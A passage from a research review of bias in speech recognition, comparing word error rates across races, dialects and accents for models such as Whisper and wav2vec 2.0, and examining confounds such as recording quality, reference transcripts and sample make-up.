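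The word "majority" can also make the claim impossible to refute. If it means whichever group has the fewest errors, every model favours the majority by definition. Researchers therefore need a measure of majority status that doesn't depend on error rates. If the training hours for each group are unknown, they can use distance from the standard variety instead, and the dialect density count is one way to measure it. This distance would also explain the Canadian result better than population does. Canada has far fewer people than the United States, but most Canadian accents are close to the American ones that are common on the web, so a model trained on American speech has already learned most of what it needs to transcribe Canadian speech.

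## The case that larger models and broader data close the gaps

People who hold this view accept that speech recognition has worked worse for some groups, but they blame narrow training data and small models, and expect the gaps to shrink as the data broadens and the models grow. Like those who think the models favour the majority, they start from the premise that a model makes more errors on a dialect when its training data contained little of it. Data from many more kinds of speaker should therefore help, especially for people whom older datasets left out, since error rates for mainstream speakers are already low and have less room to fall.

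### Varied audio from the web

For years, researchers trained and tested models on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. By 2021 the best model had a word error rate of 1.4% on its easier test set, compared with a reported 5.8% for a human transcriber. Radford and colleagues point out that models trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a human on other recordings. People usually transcribe a recording without first training on similar ones, whereas these models had trained on hundreds of hours of the same kind of speech and had partly learned patterns specific to that dataset.

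Radford and colleagues expected a model trained on varied web audio to hold up better on unfamiliar speech, so they compared Whisper large-v2 with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech. On the other English datasets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%, although Whisper had not trained on any of those datasets' training sets. On CORAAL, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 35.6% and Whisper 16.2%, which is 54.5% lower. Radford and colleagues describe no special effort to collect AAE, so optimists can cite this as a large gain for African American speakers that came simply from broader data.

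The CORAAL score is an average over all the interviews, and everyone interviewed is African American, so it does not measure a racial gap. Radford and colleagues also did not break it down by city, sex or use of AAE features. The improvement may have little to do with dialect. CORAAL consists of conversation, which differs from audiobooks regardless of who is speaking, and Whisper also made about half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0 on Switchboard and CallHome, two collections of telephone calls. The error reduction on CORAAL was close to the 55.2% average across the datasets, so Whisper improved about as much on this speech as on other speech.

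Google obtained slightly better results with mostly untranscribed audio. *Google USM* (2023) describes a model first trained on about 12 million hours of YouTube audio without transcripts. Two versions had error rates of 11.2% and 12.1% on CORAAL, compared with 13.2% for Whisper large-v2, again with no breakdown by group. The researchers got the Whisper figure by cutting the interviews into segments to limit hallucination. With its usual method for long recordings, Whisper's error rate was 23.9%, so how they ran Whisper made a bigger difference than which company's model they used.

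More data of the same kind brings smaller and smaller gains. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized versions of Whisper on different amounts of their dataset and averaged the results over 12 sets of English recordings. The WER was 30.5% with about 3,400 hours of training audio, 14.4% with 13,600 hours, 10.9% with 54,500 hours and 9.9% with the full 681,000 hours. The researchers suggest that accuracy was approaching the human level, or that the model was too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from so much data. An average over mostly mainstream speech might hide continuing gains for rarer dialects, but they did not report CORAAL separately for these runs.

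With greedy decoding, the simplest way of choosing words, Whisper's tiny model had a word error rate of 31.0% on CORAAL, a corpus of African American speech. The rate was 18.1% for small, 16.6% for medium, 19.4% for the first large model and 16.2% for large-v2. Most of the improvement came between the tiny and small models, and small has less than a sixth of the parameters of the large ones. Two NVIDIA models trained on a mixture of existing datasets had rates of 13.5% and 19.9%, so a model did not need OpenAI's large collection of web audio to do well on this speech.

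### What larger models can and cannot do

OpenAI changed the training recipe between its first large model and large-v2, which makes it harder to see what size contributes. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, kept everything else the same. They trained seven Whisper-style models, from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. In each language, the error rate closely followed a power law:

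WER(x) = βx^α

Here x is the number of parameters, β sets the overall level of errors, and α, which is negative, sets how quickly errors fall as the model grows.

Whether growth of this kind closes a gap depends on α. Suppose two groups have the same α and start with error rates of 4% and 12%. When the first group's rate halves to 2%, the second group's halves to 6%. The absolute gap falls from eight percentage points to four and keeps shrinking as the model grows, but the ratio stays at 3. The ratio falls only if the group with the higher error rate sees a larger proportional drop. General progress is therefore grounds for optimism about the absolute gap, but not about the ratio.

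Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that larger models narrow the gaps between languages. In the 50 languages with the least training data, each with under 35 hours, the average WER fell from 59% to 45% between the 1-billion and 9-billion models, a cut of about a quarter. On six sets of English recordings, the cut was 11% between the 2-billion and 9-billion models. The comparisons use different model sizes and tests, but they suggest that the languages with little data gained more. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models can mitigate bias.

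They did not test race, sex or accents of English. Their closest result is for Taiwanese Mandarin, which they treat as a minority dialect beside mainland Mandarin. Larger models transcribed it much more accurately, but when the researchers converted all the transcripts to a single writing system before counting errors, the small models did nearly as well. The small models could already recognise the sounds, and the large ones were mainly better at choosing the right characters. That improvement is useful to Taiwanese readers, but it provides little evidence about whether size helps with an unfamiliar accent.

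The same experiments also support the argument for more varied data. With a 1-billion-parameter model, increasing the same mix of recordings from 11,000 to 180,000 hours soon stopped helping in several languages. Adding another 180,000 hours from YouTube, a new source, brought large improvements in some of them, including Korean, Polish and Dutch. With only one hour of translated Japanese speech in the training set, even the larger models barely improved at translating Japanese speech into English.

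*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* reports that larger versions of Whisper made fewer errors on second-language English with every training method tested. The methods designed to promote fairness made less difference as the models grew, so developers of large models may have less need for them. However, the gap that narrowed was between training methods, not between accents.

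### Dutch speakers and three generations of models

One direct way to test this view is to run older and newer systems on the same recordings and compare groups of speakers. Fuckner, Horsman and colleagues (2023) did this for Dutch in *Uncovering Bias in ASR Systems*. They used JASMIN, a collection of children, teenagers and adults in the Netherlands and Flanders reading aloud and talking to a machine. They compared published results for an earlier system, built on the hidden Markov models that were once standard, with their own results for wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v2. The gaps and ratios below are calculated from their reported average error rates.

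| Speech and system | WER, native | WER, non-native | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier system | 19.6% | 42.7% | 23.1 points | 2.2 |
| Reading, wav2vec 2.0 | 13.2% | 28.1% | 14.9 points | 2.1 |
| Reading, Whisper | 10.2% | 18.9% | 8.7 points | 1.9 |
| Talking to a machine, earlier system | 29.4% | 43.3% | 13.9 points | 1.5 |
| Talking to a machine, wav2vec 2.0 | 22.4% | 39.0% | 16.6 points | 1.7 |
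| Talking to a machine, Whisper | 16.6% | 28.0% | 11.4 points | 1.7 |

Fuckner and colleagues conclude that the newer models are less biased overall but still biased against speakers whose accents differ from standard Dutch. The reading results fit this well, since both the absolute gap and the ratio fell. When people talked to a machine, though, the ratio rose with Whisper. Non-native speakers got much better transcripts than from the earlier system, but native speakers gained more in proportion. With wav2vec 2.0, even the absolute gap widened. The results for talking to a machine matter more in practice, because most people who use speech recognition are talking, not reading aloud.

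The native and non-native groups also differ in age. The native speakers are children, teenagers and people over 65, while the non-native adults are between 18 and 60. This difference makes the size of each gap uncertain, but it affects all three systems, so it casts less doubt on the trend across them.

The study's most encouraging results are for regional accents. On read speech, the earlier system had a WER of 30.1% for Flemish teenagers and 14.0% for teenagers from the west of the Netherlands. With Whisper the rates were 8.6% and 9.5%, so the gap had disappeared. Error rates also fell for older speakers in the Netherlands, but the rate for those from the south remained about twice the rate for those from the north. It fell from 25.0% to 12.0% for southerners and from 13.3% to 5.9% for northerners.

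### The Fair-Speech results

The strongest evidence on race comes from Meta's Fair-Speech dataset of spoken commands. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how 593 paid speakers recorded themselves on their phones. They responded in their own words to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends. The researchers avoided scripts because they wanted natural pauses and thought that people might mispronounce unfamiliar names when reading them. The commands cover seven areas, including music, messaging, calling and dictation, and last 7.4 seconds on average.

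The largest ethnic groups were Black (180 people), white (124) and Native American (105), followed by Asian (82) and Hispanic (63). There were only 22 Pacific Islanders and 17 people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, so the results for those two groups are less certain. Annotators transcribed each recording until three of them agreed, and linguists settled the tenth of recordings on which they did not. In a final check of 200 recordings, the human transcripts had an error rate of 1.47%, which is low but still matters when the best models have error rates of around 4%.

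Veliche and colleagues tested four models. They trained the first, a transducer with about 50 million parameters, on 29,800 hours of transcribed English video. The second has about 290 million parameters and was trained on over 2 million hours of social media video, of which people transcribed 29,800 hours and larger models transcribed the rest. The other two were Whisper small and Whisper large-v2. The table gives the error rates for Black and white speakers, and the gaps and ratios calculated from them.

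| Model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, 29,800 hours | 14.21% | 6.29% | 7.92 points | 2.26 |
| Video, over 2 million hours | 4.90% | 4.03% | 0.87 points | 1.22 |
| Whisper small | 16.99% | 4.51% | 12.48 points | 3.77 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 9.52% | 3.96% | 5.56 points | 2.40 |

Errors fell by 66% for Black speakers and 36% for white speakers between the two video models, and by 44% and 12% between the two Whisper models. Because errors fell proportionally more for Black speakers, both measures of the gap improved in both pairs. Black speakers no longer had the highest error rate with the second video model, since Hispanic speakers had a higher one, 5.09%. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, which retested Whisper on Fair-Speech in 2026, also found that the max/min ratio across ethnic groups fell as the model grew. However, its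 figures for individual groups conflict with the ones above, and the ratio across accents in another dataset rose.

Not all the other gaps on Fair-Speech changed in the same way as the racial gap. Veliche and colleagues calculate the relative gap as the difference between two groups' error rates divided by the higher rate. The relative gap between income groups rose from 31% with the first video model to 38% with the second, although the absolute gap shrank. The relative gap between first-language and second-language speakers rose from 41% with Whisper small to 47% with large-v2. Second-language speakers had the lower error rate, 3.78% against 6.11% with large-v2. One likely reason is that most of the Black speakers, who had the highest error rate with Whisper, grew up speaking English and so raised the first-language average.

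### Whether data or size made the difference

The second video model had at least 67 times as much training audio as the first and nearly six times as many parameters. Veliche and colleagues did not train a small model on the large dataset or a large model on the small one, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed. The two Whisper models are a better test of size because OpenAI trained both on the same collection of web audio, though it trained large-v2 for longer and with extra techniques.

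Veliche and colleagues write that data may not be enough to make a model fair, because all their models had trained on more than a million hours and still had large gaps. But they report training the first video model on 29,800 hours, or 148,900 after they added distorted and sped-up copies. They also say Whisper trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours with machine-made transcripts. OpenAI's *Whisper* documentation gives these figures for large-v3, which the study did not test. The versions it tested were trained on 680,000 hours. Large-v2 could not have trained on the 4 million hours, because OpenAI used large-v2 to transcribe them.

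Only one of the four models had more than a million hours of training audio, and it had by far the smallest gap between Black and white speakers. The raw error rates therefore support the optimistic case more than Veliche and colleagues suggest. But they do not show that the number of hours is the deciding factor, because Whisper small had far more training audio and more parameters than the first video model, yet made more errors on Black speakers' commands.

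Researchers can also study the effect of size by pruning, which means removing parts of a trained model. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that absolute gaps on Fair-Speech widened as more was pruned from models that pass speech to an LLM. This would be expected if extra capacity mainly helps speakers who are harder to recognise. On Common Voice recordings in English, Danish and Dutch, the gaps generally persisted but did not consistently widen. Pruning a model is also different from training a smaller one, so these results are only indirect evidence about the effect of making models larger.

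### A regression that disagrees with the raw figures

The main difficulty for the optimistic reading comes from Veliche and colleagues' own statistics. Raw error rates can mislead when a group has few speakers, because one person who is very hard to recognise may contribute dozens of recordings. To deal with this, they used a method that Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, had developed, called mixed-effects Poisson regression. It models the number of errors to expect in each recording:

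log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + other factors

Because the terms are logarithms, the expected number of errors is the number of words multiplied by one factor for the speaker's group and another for the individual. The method assumes that the logarithms of the individual factors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so it can attribute an unusually high error rate to one person instead of to everyone in the group. Dividing one group's factor by another's gives the ratio of expected errors between typical members of the two groups.

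Veliche and colleagues applied this to the second video model, the one with the smallest raw gap. White speakers had 0.51 times the error rate of Black speakers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.57. The raw rates, 4.03% for white speakers and 4.90% for Black speakers, give a ratio of 0.82, far outside that interval. Veliche and colleagues do not reconcile the two results. The results also conflict for Hispanic speakers, whose raw error rate was slightly higher than that of Black speakers but only 0.54 times as high in the regression.

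Both kinds of figure can be right. Suppose nine of ten white speakers have an error rate of 2% and the tenth has 22%, while ten Black speakers all have 5%. If everyone says the same number of words, the raw rates are 4% and 5%. But a typical white speaker has less than half the error rate of a typical Black speaker, and the regression would give a result close to that. If Fair-Speech is like this, the raw gap is small because a few white speakers have very poor transcripts, and most Black speakers are still at a disadvantage.

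Veliche and colleagues may also have analysed the wrong set of transcripts, because some of the regression's ratios are closer to the raw ratios for the first video model than to those for the second. With the first model, the raw rate for Hispanic speakers was 0.54 times that for Black speakers, exactly as in the regression, and the rate for second-language speakers was 0.79 times that for first-language speakers, compared with 0.82 in the regression. With the second model, the raw ratios were 1.04 and 1.01. This explanation is a guess, and the ratio for Native American speakers does not fit it well.

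The regression may also fail to adjust for other differences between the groups. Many more of the Black speakers' recordings came from men than from women, and men had higher error rates with all four models. The formula can include such factors, but Veliche and colleagues mention only the group and the speaker. Speakers worded their own commands, so what they said could also affect the error rates. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) extends the method to take the meaning of each recording into account. It also models inserted words separately from substitutions and deletions, which should help with models that hallucinate, because one hallucination can add many words.

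Even if the ratio of 0.51 is correct, it doesn't show that larger models and broader data failed to narrow the racial gap. Veliche and colleagues ran the regression on only one model, so there is no adjusted figure for the smaller video model to compare it with. If correct, though, the ratio does mean that the near-equality in the raw rates, the best single result for the optimistic view, can't be taken at face value. Other researchers could run the same regression on both versions of Whisper, since those models and the Fair-Speech recordings are public.

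## The case that the tests overstate or misplace the gaps

A word error rate depends on the model, but also on the microphone, who wrote the reference transcript and which speakers were sampled. If any of these other factors differs between two groups of speakers, their error rates can differ even when a model handles both kinds of speech equally well. On this view, some published gaps are larger than the real ones, and others appear to reflect age or first language but have another cause. The view is compatible with real bias, and most of the researchers whose work supports it think some bias exists.

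### Princeville on tape and on film

*Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) tested Whisper large-v2 on the 231 interviews in the 2021 release of CORAAL, which different investigators collected with different equipment. The Princeville interviews and the older of two sets from Washington are on tape. The others are digital, but interviewees on the Lower East Side of Manhattan did not have their own microphones.

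Li and colleagues cut the interviews into single utterances and kept those in which only the interviewee spoke. On these clips, Whisper had a WER of 56% for Princeville, North Carolina, and 25% to 27% for the two Georgia sites (Atlanta and Valdosta). They doubted that speech in North Carolina differed enough from speech in Georgia to double the error rate, so they looked for a better recording of people from Princeville and found a documentary, *This Side of the River*. In it, residents talk about everyday topics much as they do in CORAAL, but are recorded with professional equipment. On 316 utterances from the film, the WER was 29.31%, about half the rate for the Princeville interviews in CORAAL.

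Li and colleagues also ran Whisper on whole interviews, including the interviewer's speech. The average WER across the seven sets was 22.2%, compared with 34.35% for separate clips, perhaps because longer audio gives the model more context and interviewers are easier to transcribe. The paper's figures for each site are inconsistent and need checking before reuse. One sentence gives Princeville 26.55%, Rochester 33.16% and the Lower East Side 13.67%, while the next gives Princeville 33.16% and the Lower East Side 26.55%. The second version is probably right, because it matches the order of sites elsewhere in the paper. It also gives the lowest rate to Rochester, where the commercial systems did well in 2020.

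The table uses the second version. Its last column shows how hard each site's language was to predict. The researchers trained a small language model on the transcripts from each site and measured its letter-by-letter perplexity on transcripts from the other six.

| Site | Recording | WER, whole interviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | Digital | 13.67% | 7.0–7.9 |
| Valdosta | Digital | 19.09% | 8.1–10.7 |
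| Washington, later set | Digital | 19.78% | 7.8–8.4 |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21.05% | 8.0–9.1 |
| Washington, older set | Tape | 22.12% | 7.4–8.5 |
| Lower East Side | Digital, no interviewee microphone | 26.55% | 6.7–7.8 |
| Princeville | Tape | 33.16% | 9.0–13.8 |

The Lower East Side is good evidence that recording conditions matter. Its language was the easiest to predict, yet it had the second-highest error rate, and the missing microphone is the obvious explanation. Other rows support this less. In Washington, the older tapes had an error rate only 2.3 points higher than the digital recordings, so tape does not always make a large difference. Rochester and Atlanta are both digital and still differ by more than seven points.

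### Why the film does not remove the racial gap

Li and colleagues describe the problem as confounding. A confounder affects the outcome, is more common in one group than in another, and is not part of what the researcher wants to measure. Recording quality is a confounder in CORAAL because poor audio raises the error rate, is more common in recordings from a place where people use many AAE features, and is not part of how people speak. A researcher who compares Princeville with Rochester is therefore comparing both dialects and recording equipment.

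The recordings may explain part of the link between AAE features and error rates in Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 audit. Of the three places where its Black speakers lived, Princeville had both the highest error rate and the most AAE features. But leaving Princeville out would shrink the racial gap without closing it, because the median error rate for Black speakers was still 31% in Washington and 18% in Sacramento.

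The film is limited evidence. It supplied 316 utterances, compared with 2,821 in the Princeville test set, and film editors tend to choose people who speak clearly. The residents may also have shifted towards Mainstream US English on camera. Perplexity was higher for Princeville than for any other site, so Princeville differs from the other sites in its language as well as its recordings. Most importantly, Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so their result cannot show how much of the gap between Black and white speakers comes from recordings. It does show that the 56% is a poor estimate of how well Whisper handles Princeville speech in good conditions.

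Li and colleagues tried to improve Whisper by fine-tuning its decoder on about 75,000 CORAAL utterances, leaving the encoder unchanged. The average WER fell from 34.35% to 27.15% on the CORAAL clips but rose from 29.31% to 82.07% on the film. The researchers had not expected this and do not explain it. Because the encoder stayed the same, the model could not have learned to represent AAE sounds better. It may instead have learned which words CORAAL speakers use and how CORAAL's transcribers write them down. They also divided the data by utterance, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. An improvement on CORAAL is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at AAE in general.

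Two other studies test more directly whether recording quality explains racial gaps. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) estimated how loud the speech was relative to background noise in every Fair-Speech recording and adjusted the error rates for it, using 34 combinations of Whisper-family model and compression setting. The difference between ethnic groups remained statistically significant in all 34, and the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest rose by 15% on average. That rise doesn't necessarily mean the gaps widened, because taking the same amount off both rates also raises the ratio. But if noise were the main cause of the differences, the adjustment should have removed most of them. Ginjala and colleagues point out that their estimate does not capture echo or distortion, so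 some of the effect of recording quality may remain.

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded nurses' home visits in New York City. Nurse and patient wore the same kind of clip-on microphone, and the team chose long recordings with little background noise. All four systems they tested, including Whisper large-v3, were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of this research, Amazon's general service, the most accurate of the four, had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Differences in microphones cannot explain that gap. However, the 860 utterances came from only five Black and five white patients, many of them probably old and ill, so one or two people with unclear speech could account for much of it.

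### When two transcripts are both right

Even with perfect audio, researchers need a reference transcript, and careful people can write down the same speech differently. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this problem. It compares the original transcript of about 10 hours of CORAAL, made by linguists who know AAE, with three that the researchers ordered from commercial services, asking for verbatim transcription each time. Two came from Rev, one of them ordered with a tag saying that the speakers were African American, and the third came from Amberscript.

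One professional human transcript scored against another, as if it were machine output, had a WER of 10% to 20%. That is not far below the 22.2% that Li and colleagues measured for Whisper on whole CORAAL interviews, although the two studies used different selections. Changing the reference transcript also moved the error rates of Whisper and Rev's own ASR system by about five points, so a reported WER of 20% on this speech could have been 15% or 25%.

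Heuser and colleagues found that transcribers differed most in how much hesitation they kept, such as "um", repeated words and abandoned sentences. Grammar was the second-largest difference. In its style guide, Rev tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". These two instructions rarely conflict when the speaker uses Mainstream US English, but they often do when the speaker uses AAE, because many people learned at school that AAE grammar is incorrect.

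Suppose someone says "he a pastor" and the system writes "he is a pastor". If the reference transcript is verbatim, the system has added one word to a three-word sentence, a WER of 33%. If the transcriber tidied the grammar, the system has made no errors, but a system that wrote exactly what the speaker said would have a WER of 25%. In both cases, a mismatch between system and reference adds errors for AAE speakers that Mainstream speakers do not get.

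Heuser and colleagues included no white speakers, so they could not measure how much this contributes to the racial gap. The 2020 audit allows a rough estimate. In the snippets its linguist coded, AAE grammar features occurred about once every hundred words. If each had produced one scoring error, together they would have added about one point to the WER, but the gap between Black and white speakers was 16 points. Grammar conventions therefore cannot explain a gap of that size. They could matter more for speakers who use many more of these features, or for gaps of one or two points between modern systems.

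Rules for transcribing hesitations affect everyone's measured error rate, but they have a larger effect for people who hesitate often. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 models on stuttered speech with two references, one with every repetition and one with only the words the speaker intended. The models ranked differently on the two references, since a system that removes repetitions scores worse on the first and better on the second. Zolnoori and colleagues kept every "um" and repetition in their reference because these can be signs of cognitive impairment. This is sensible in medicine, but it raises the measured error rate of any system that leaves them out.

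WER is also a weak measure of whether a transcript preserves meaning. Li and colleagues compared the meaning of Whisper's output with that of the reference, using software that represents each text as a list of numbers and scores how similar the two lists are. Of the 766 utterances with a WER above 80%, 53 (7%) had a similarity above 0.8, which the researchers consider high. Some transcripts with very poor WER scores are therefore usable, but across the whole set, a higher WER usually went with a greater loss of meaning.

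A better method is to let the reference contain more than one correct answer. *asr_eval* (2026) lets annotators mark alternative wordings and optional words. If "is" were marked optional, both versions of the sentence about the pastor would count as correct. For German dialects, *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) pairs each recording with a dialect transcript and a Standard German one. It sorts the words in Whisper large-v3's output into those that match the standard version, those that differ but are valid, and real errors. Such scoring suits voice assistants and search, where the speaker wants the system to understand a request. It would be a poor choice for court records, because it would hide cases where the system had rewritten a witness's words.

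### Two sets of figures for Fair-Speech

Researchers can also get different results from the same model, recordings and reference transcripts. Testing Whisper small on Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues at Meta reported a WER of 4.51% for white speakers and 16.99% for Black speakers, a ratio of 3.8. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, from Ohio State University, reported 10.5% and 18.6% for the same model and dataset, a ratio of 1.8. The two figures for Black speakers are fairly close, but Ohio State's figure for white speakers is more than double Meta's.

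The two teams also disagree about what the speakers did. The Ohio State team says everyone read the same sentences, so that differences in vocabulary could not affect the results. Veliche and colleagues say speakers worded their own commands, and their account is more reliable because they collected the data. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* also describes the speakers as speaking, not reading. Some of the gaps on Fair-Speech could therefore come from what people chose to say. This does not explain the conflict between the two sets of figures, because both teams used the same recordings.

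The cause of the difference is unknown. The Ohio State team used greedy decoding and Whisper's own normaliser, and Meta's paper gives no comparable detail for its Whisper tests. Hallucination is an unlikely explanation, since inserted words made up only 0.78 points of the 10.5% WER for white speakers. The newer Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 2.8% on the same recordings in the same study, so the recordings are not unusually difficult.

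Recording length is a possible clue. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* left out Fair-Speech recordings shorter than half a second or longer than 30 seconds. Comparing its counts with the full dataset's shows that this removed 54 recordings, half of them from white speakers.

| Group | WER, Meta | WER, Ohio State | Difference | Recordings outside 0.5–30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.51% | 10.5% | +6.0 points | 27 of 5,646 |
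| Native American | 5.30% | 9.7% | +4.4 points | 16 of 4,632 |
| Hispanic | 5.84% | 7.6% | +1.8 points | 3 of 2,814 |
| Black | 16.99% | 18.6% | +1.6 points | 8 of 7,807 |
| Middle Eastern | 7.99% | 9.5% | +1.5 points | 0 of 749 |
| Pacific Islander | 5.99% | 6.4% | +0.4 points | 0 of 969 |
| Asian | 4.93% | 4.6% | −0.3 points | 0 of 3,854 |

The groups with the largest share of these recordings also have the results that differ most. Whisper's window is 30 seconds long, so if the Ohio State software transcribed only the first window, every later word would count as a deletion. This is a guess, and it probably cannot explain the whole difference. Veliche and colleagues report that the longest recordings last around a minute, so the missing part would be about 2% of the white speakers' audio. It would be a larger share of their words if long recordings have fewer pauses. *Pruning for Efficiency,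 Paying in Fairness* excluded these recordings and still found a higher error rate for white speakers (20.6%) than for Asian speakers (13.7%), but it used a different and much less accurate system, in which Whisper's encoder feeds a text model.

With Whisper large-v3, the Ohio State team found error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, and concluded that larger versions of Whisper narrow the racial gap. With large-v2, Meta found 9.52% and 3.96%. The two rates for Black speakers are similar, so whether a large gap remains depends almost entirely on which figure for white speakers is right. The finding that large-v3 does better for Asian, Hispanic and Pacific Islander speakers than for white speakers also depends on the 9.4% figure. In Meta's test of large-v2, the error rates for these four groups were all between 3.7% and 4.0%.

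### Who happens to be in each group

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* also uses Fair-Speech to examine how the make-up of a sample can mislead. The researchers tested Whisper medium and two versions of wav2vec 2.0 after removing noisy recordings and speakers with extreme error rates. At first, people aged 31 to 45 appeared to have higher error rates than younger and older adults, which is suspicious because voices change little in middle age. When the researchers compared only groups that matched on ethnicity, first language and the other recorded traits, the age difference and the overall difference between men and women disappeared, but the difference between Black and white speakers remained.

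Matching also supported the explanation that Black speakers raise the average error rate of first-language speakers on Fair-Speech. Black speakers were the only first-language group with clearly higher error rates.

The drawback of matching is that it leaves few people in each group. The paper gives a formula for the number of speakers that a comparison needs:

n > 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here n is the number of speakers in each group, δ is the gap to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The two z values depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed gap the researcher accepts. With the usual z values and a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 140. More recordings from the same people help only a little, because they do not add speakers. Fair-Speech has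 180 Black speakers and 124 white speakers but only 22 Pacific Islanders, and the nurses' study had five patients in each group.

The paper recommends removing extreme speakers from small samples, but this can hide real failures. Someone whose WER is above 100% may have had a broken microphone, or may be the kind of person for whom the system fails. Reporting results with and without such speakers would show how much they affect the findings.

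### What a well-controlled test needs

A better test of racial bias would record Black and white speakers from the same region on the same equipment, with enough people in each group to detect a gap of a few points. It would also measure how much AAE each person uses, since race alone is a poor guide to dialect. People who know the dialect should write the references and mark acceptable alternatives before seeing any system's output. The published results should include the transcript of every recording, the normaliser and the method for handling long audio, so that other researchers could quickly resolve a conflict like the one over Fair-Speech.

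Having everyone say the same words, as in the matched phrases that Koenecke and colleagues compared, isolates pronunciation but leaves out a dialect's own grammar and vocabulary, so whether to do it depends on the question. A complete test would have each person both read a fixed text and talk freely. Testers face a similar choice about whether to equalize recording quality. If poorer people have worse phones and noisier homes, their transcripts really are worse, and a test in a quiet room would miss this. A better microphone would solve that problem, but not the separate one of a model that mistranscribes a dialect.

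Researchers could also measure the effect of tape without new recordings. They could add the hiss and muffled sound of the Princeville cassettes to CORAAL's digital interviews and to interviews with white speakers, then measure how much each group's error rate rises. If the rise were close to the 27-point difference between the Princeville tapes and the film, equipment would explain most of that difference. If it were only a few points, as the two Washington sets suggest, the film's speakers or their way of talking would be the more likely reason.

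## Whether newer and larger models narrow the accent gap

Accent is useful for testing whether gaps shrink as speech recognition improves, because people from many countries have recorded themselves reading the same English text. An improved model may be a larger version of an earlier design, or a new system with different data, design and purpose. New systems are often larger too, so the effect of size is easy to confuse with the effect of these other changes.

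### Whisper from tiny to large

Roll and Graham tested whether the gap between first-language and second-language speakers widens as models grow. They ran ten models, six of them from the Whisper family, on seven collections of recordings. The table gives the error rates for five sizes of Whisper on the 69-word paragraph that every speaker in the Speech Accent Archive reads, along with the gaps and ratios calculated from them.

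| Whisper model | WER, first-language | WER, second-language | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 points | 3.8 |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |

When a second-language speaker read the paragraph, the tiny model made about eight errors on average and the large model about three. For a first-language speaker, the average fell from two or three errors to fewer than one. At every step up in size, the absolute gap between the groups shrank, but the ratio of second-language to first-language errors rose. This is because errors fell by a larger percentage for first-language speakers, with a total drop from tiny to large of 75%, compared with 65% for second-language speakers.

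Most of the rise in the ratio came between the tiny and small models. The change from medium to large is too small to interpret, because a first-language rate of 0.9% could be anything from 0.85% to 0.95% before rounding, which puts the ratio between 4.4 and 4.9. Scoring rules also matter at rates this low. Roll and Graham's normaliser deletes digits, so a model that wrote "6", "5" and "3" for the three numbers in the paragraph would have a WER of 4.3% even if it recognised every word correctly.

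### Progress or worsening

Roll and Graham call this pattern a "scaling law of disparity". They measure disparity as the gap in WER between second-language and first-language speakers, divided by the first-language WER. On this measure, the large model is worse than the tiny one because first-language speakers, who already had the best transcripts, improved the most in proportion. The same table can also be read as evidence that scale helps, since WER fell by 7.7 points for second-language speakers and only 2.7 for first-language speakers.

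Researchers in public health have had this argument for years. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant deaths in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between Black and white death rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 per 1,000 births, but the relative gap rose from 0.64 to 1.07. They also work out when the two measures disagree. Let p be the rate for the worse-off group and q the rate for the better-off group. If both rates fall, the ratio falls only if the absolute gap shrinks by more than:

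(p − q) × (fall in q ÷ q)

For Whisper, the gap needed to shrink by 8.3 × (2.7 ÷ 3.6), or 6.2 points, to keep the ratio from rising. It shrank by only 5.0 points, so the ratio rose. To prevent this, the large model would have needed a second-language WER of 3.0% instead of 4.2%.

Such disagreement is common when one group's rate is far below the other's. Moonesinghe and Beckles calculated how often the two measures move in the same direction when both rates change at random. If the rates start out nearly equal, they do so 97% of the time. If one rate is four times the other, their figures imply that the measures move in opposite directions more than a third of the time.

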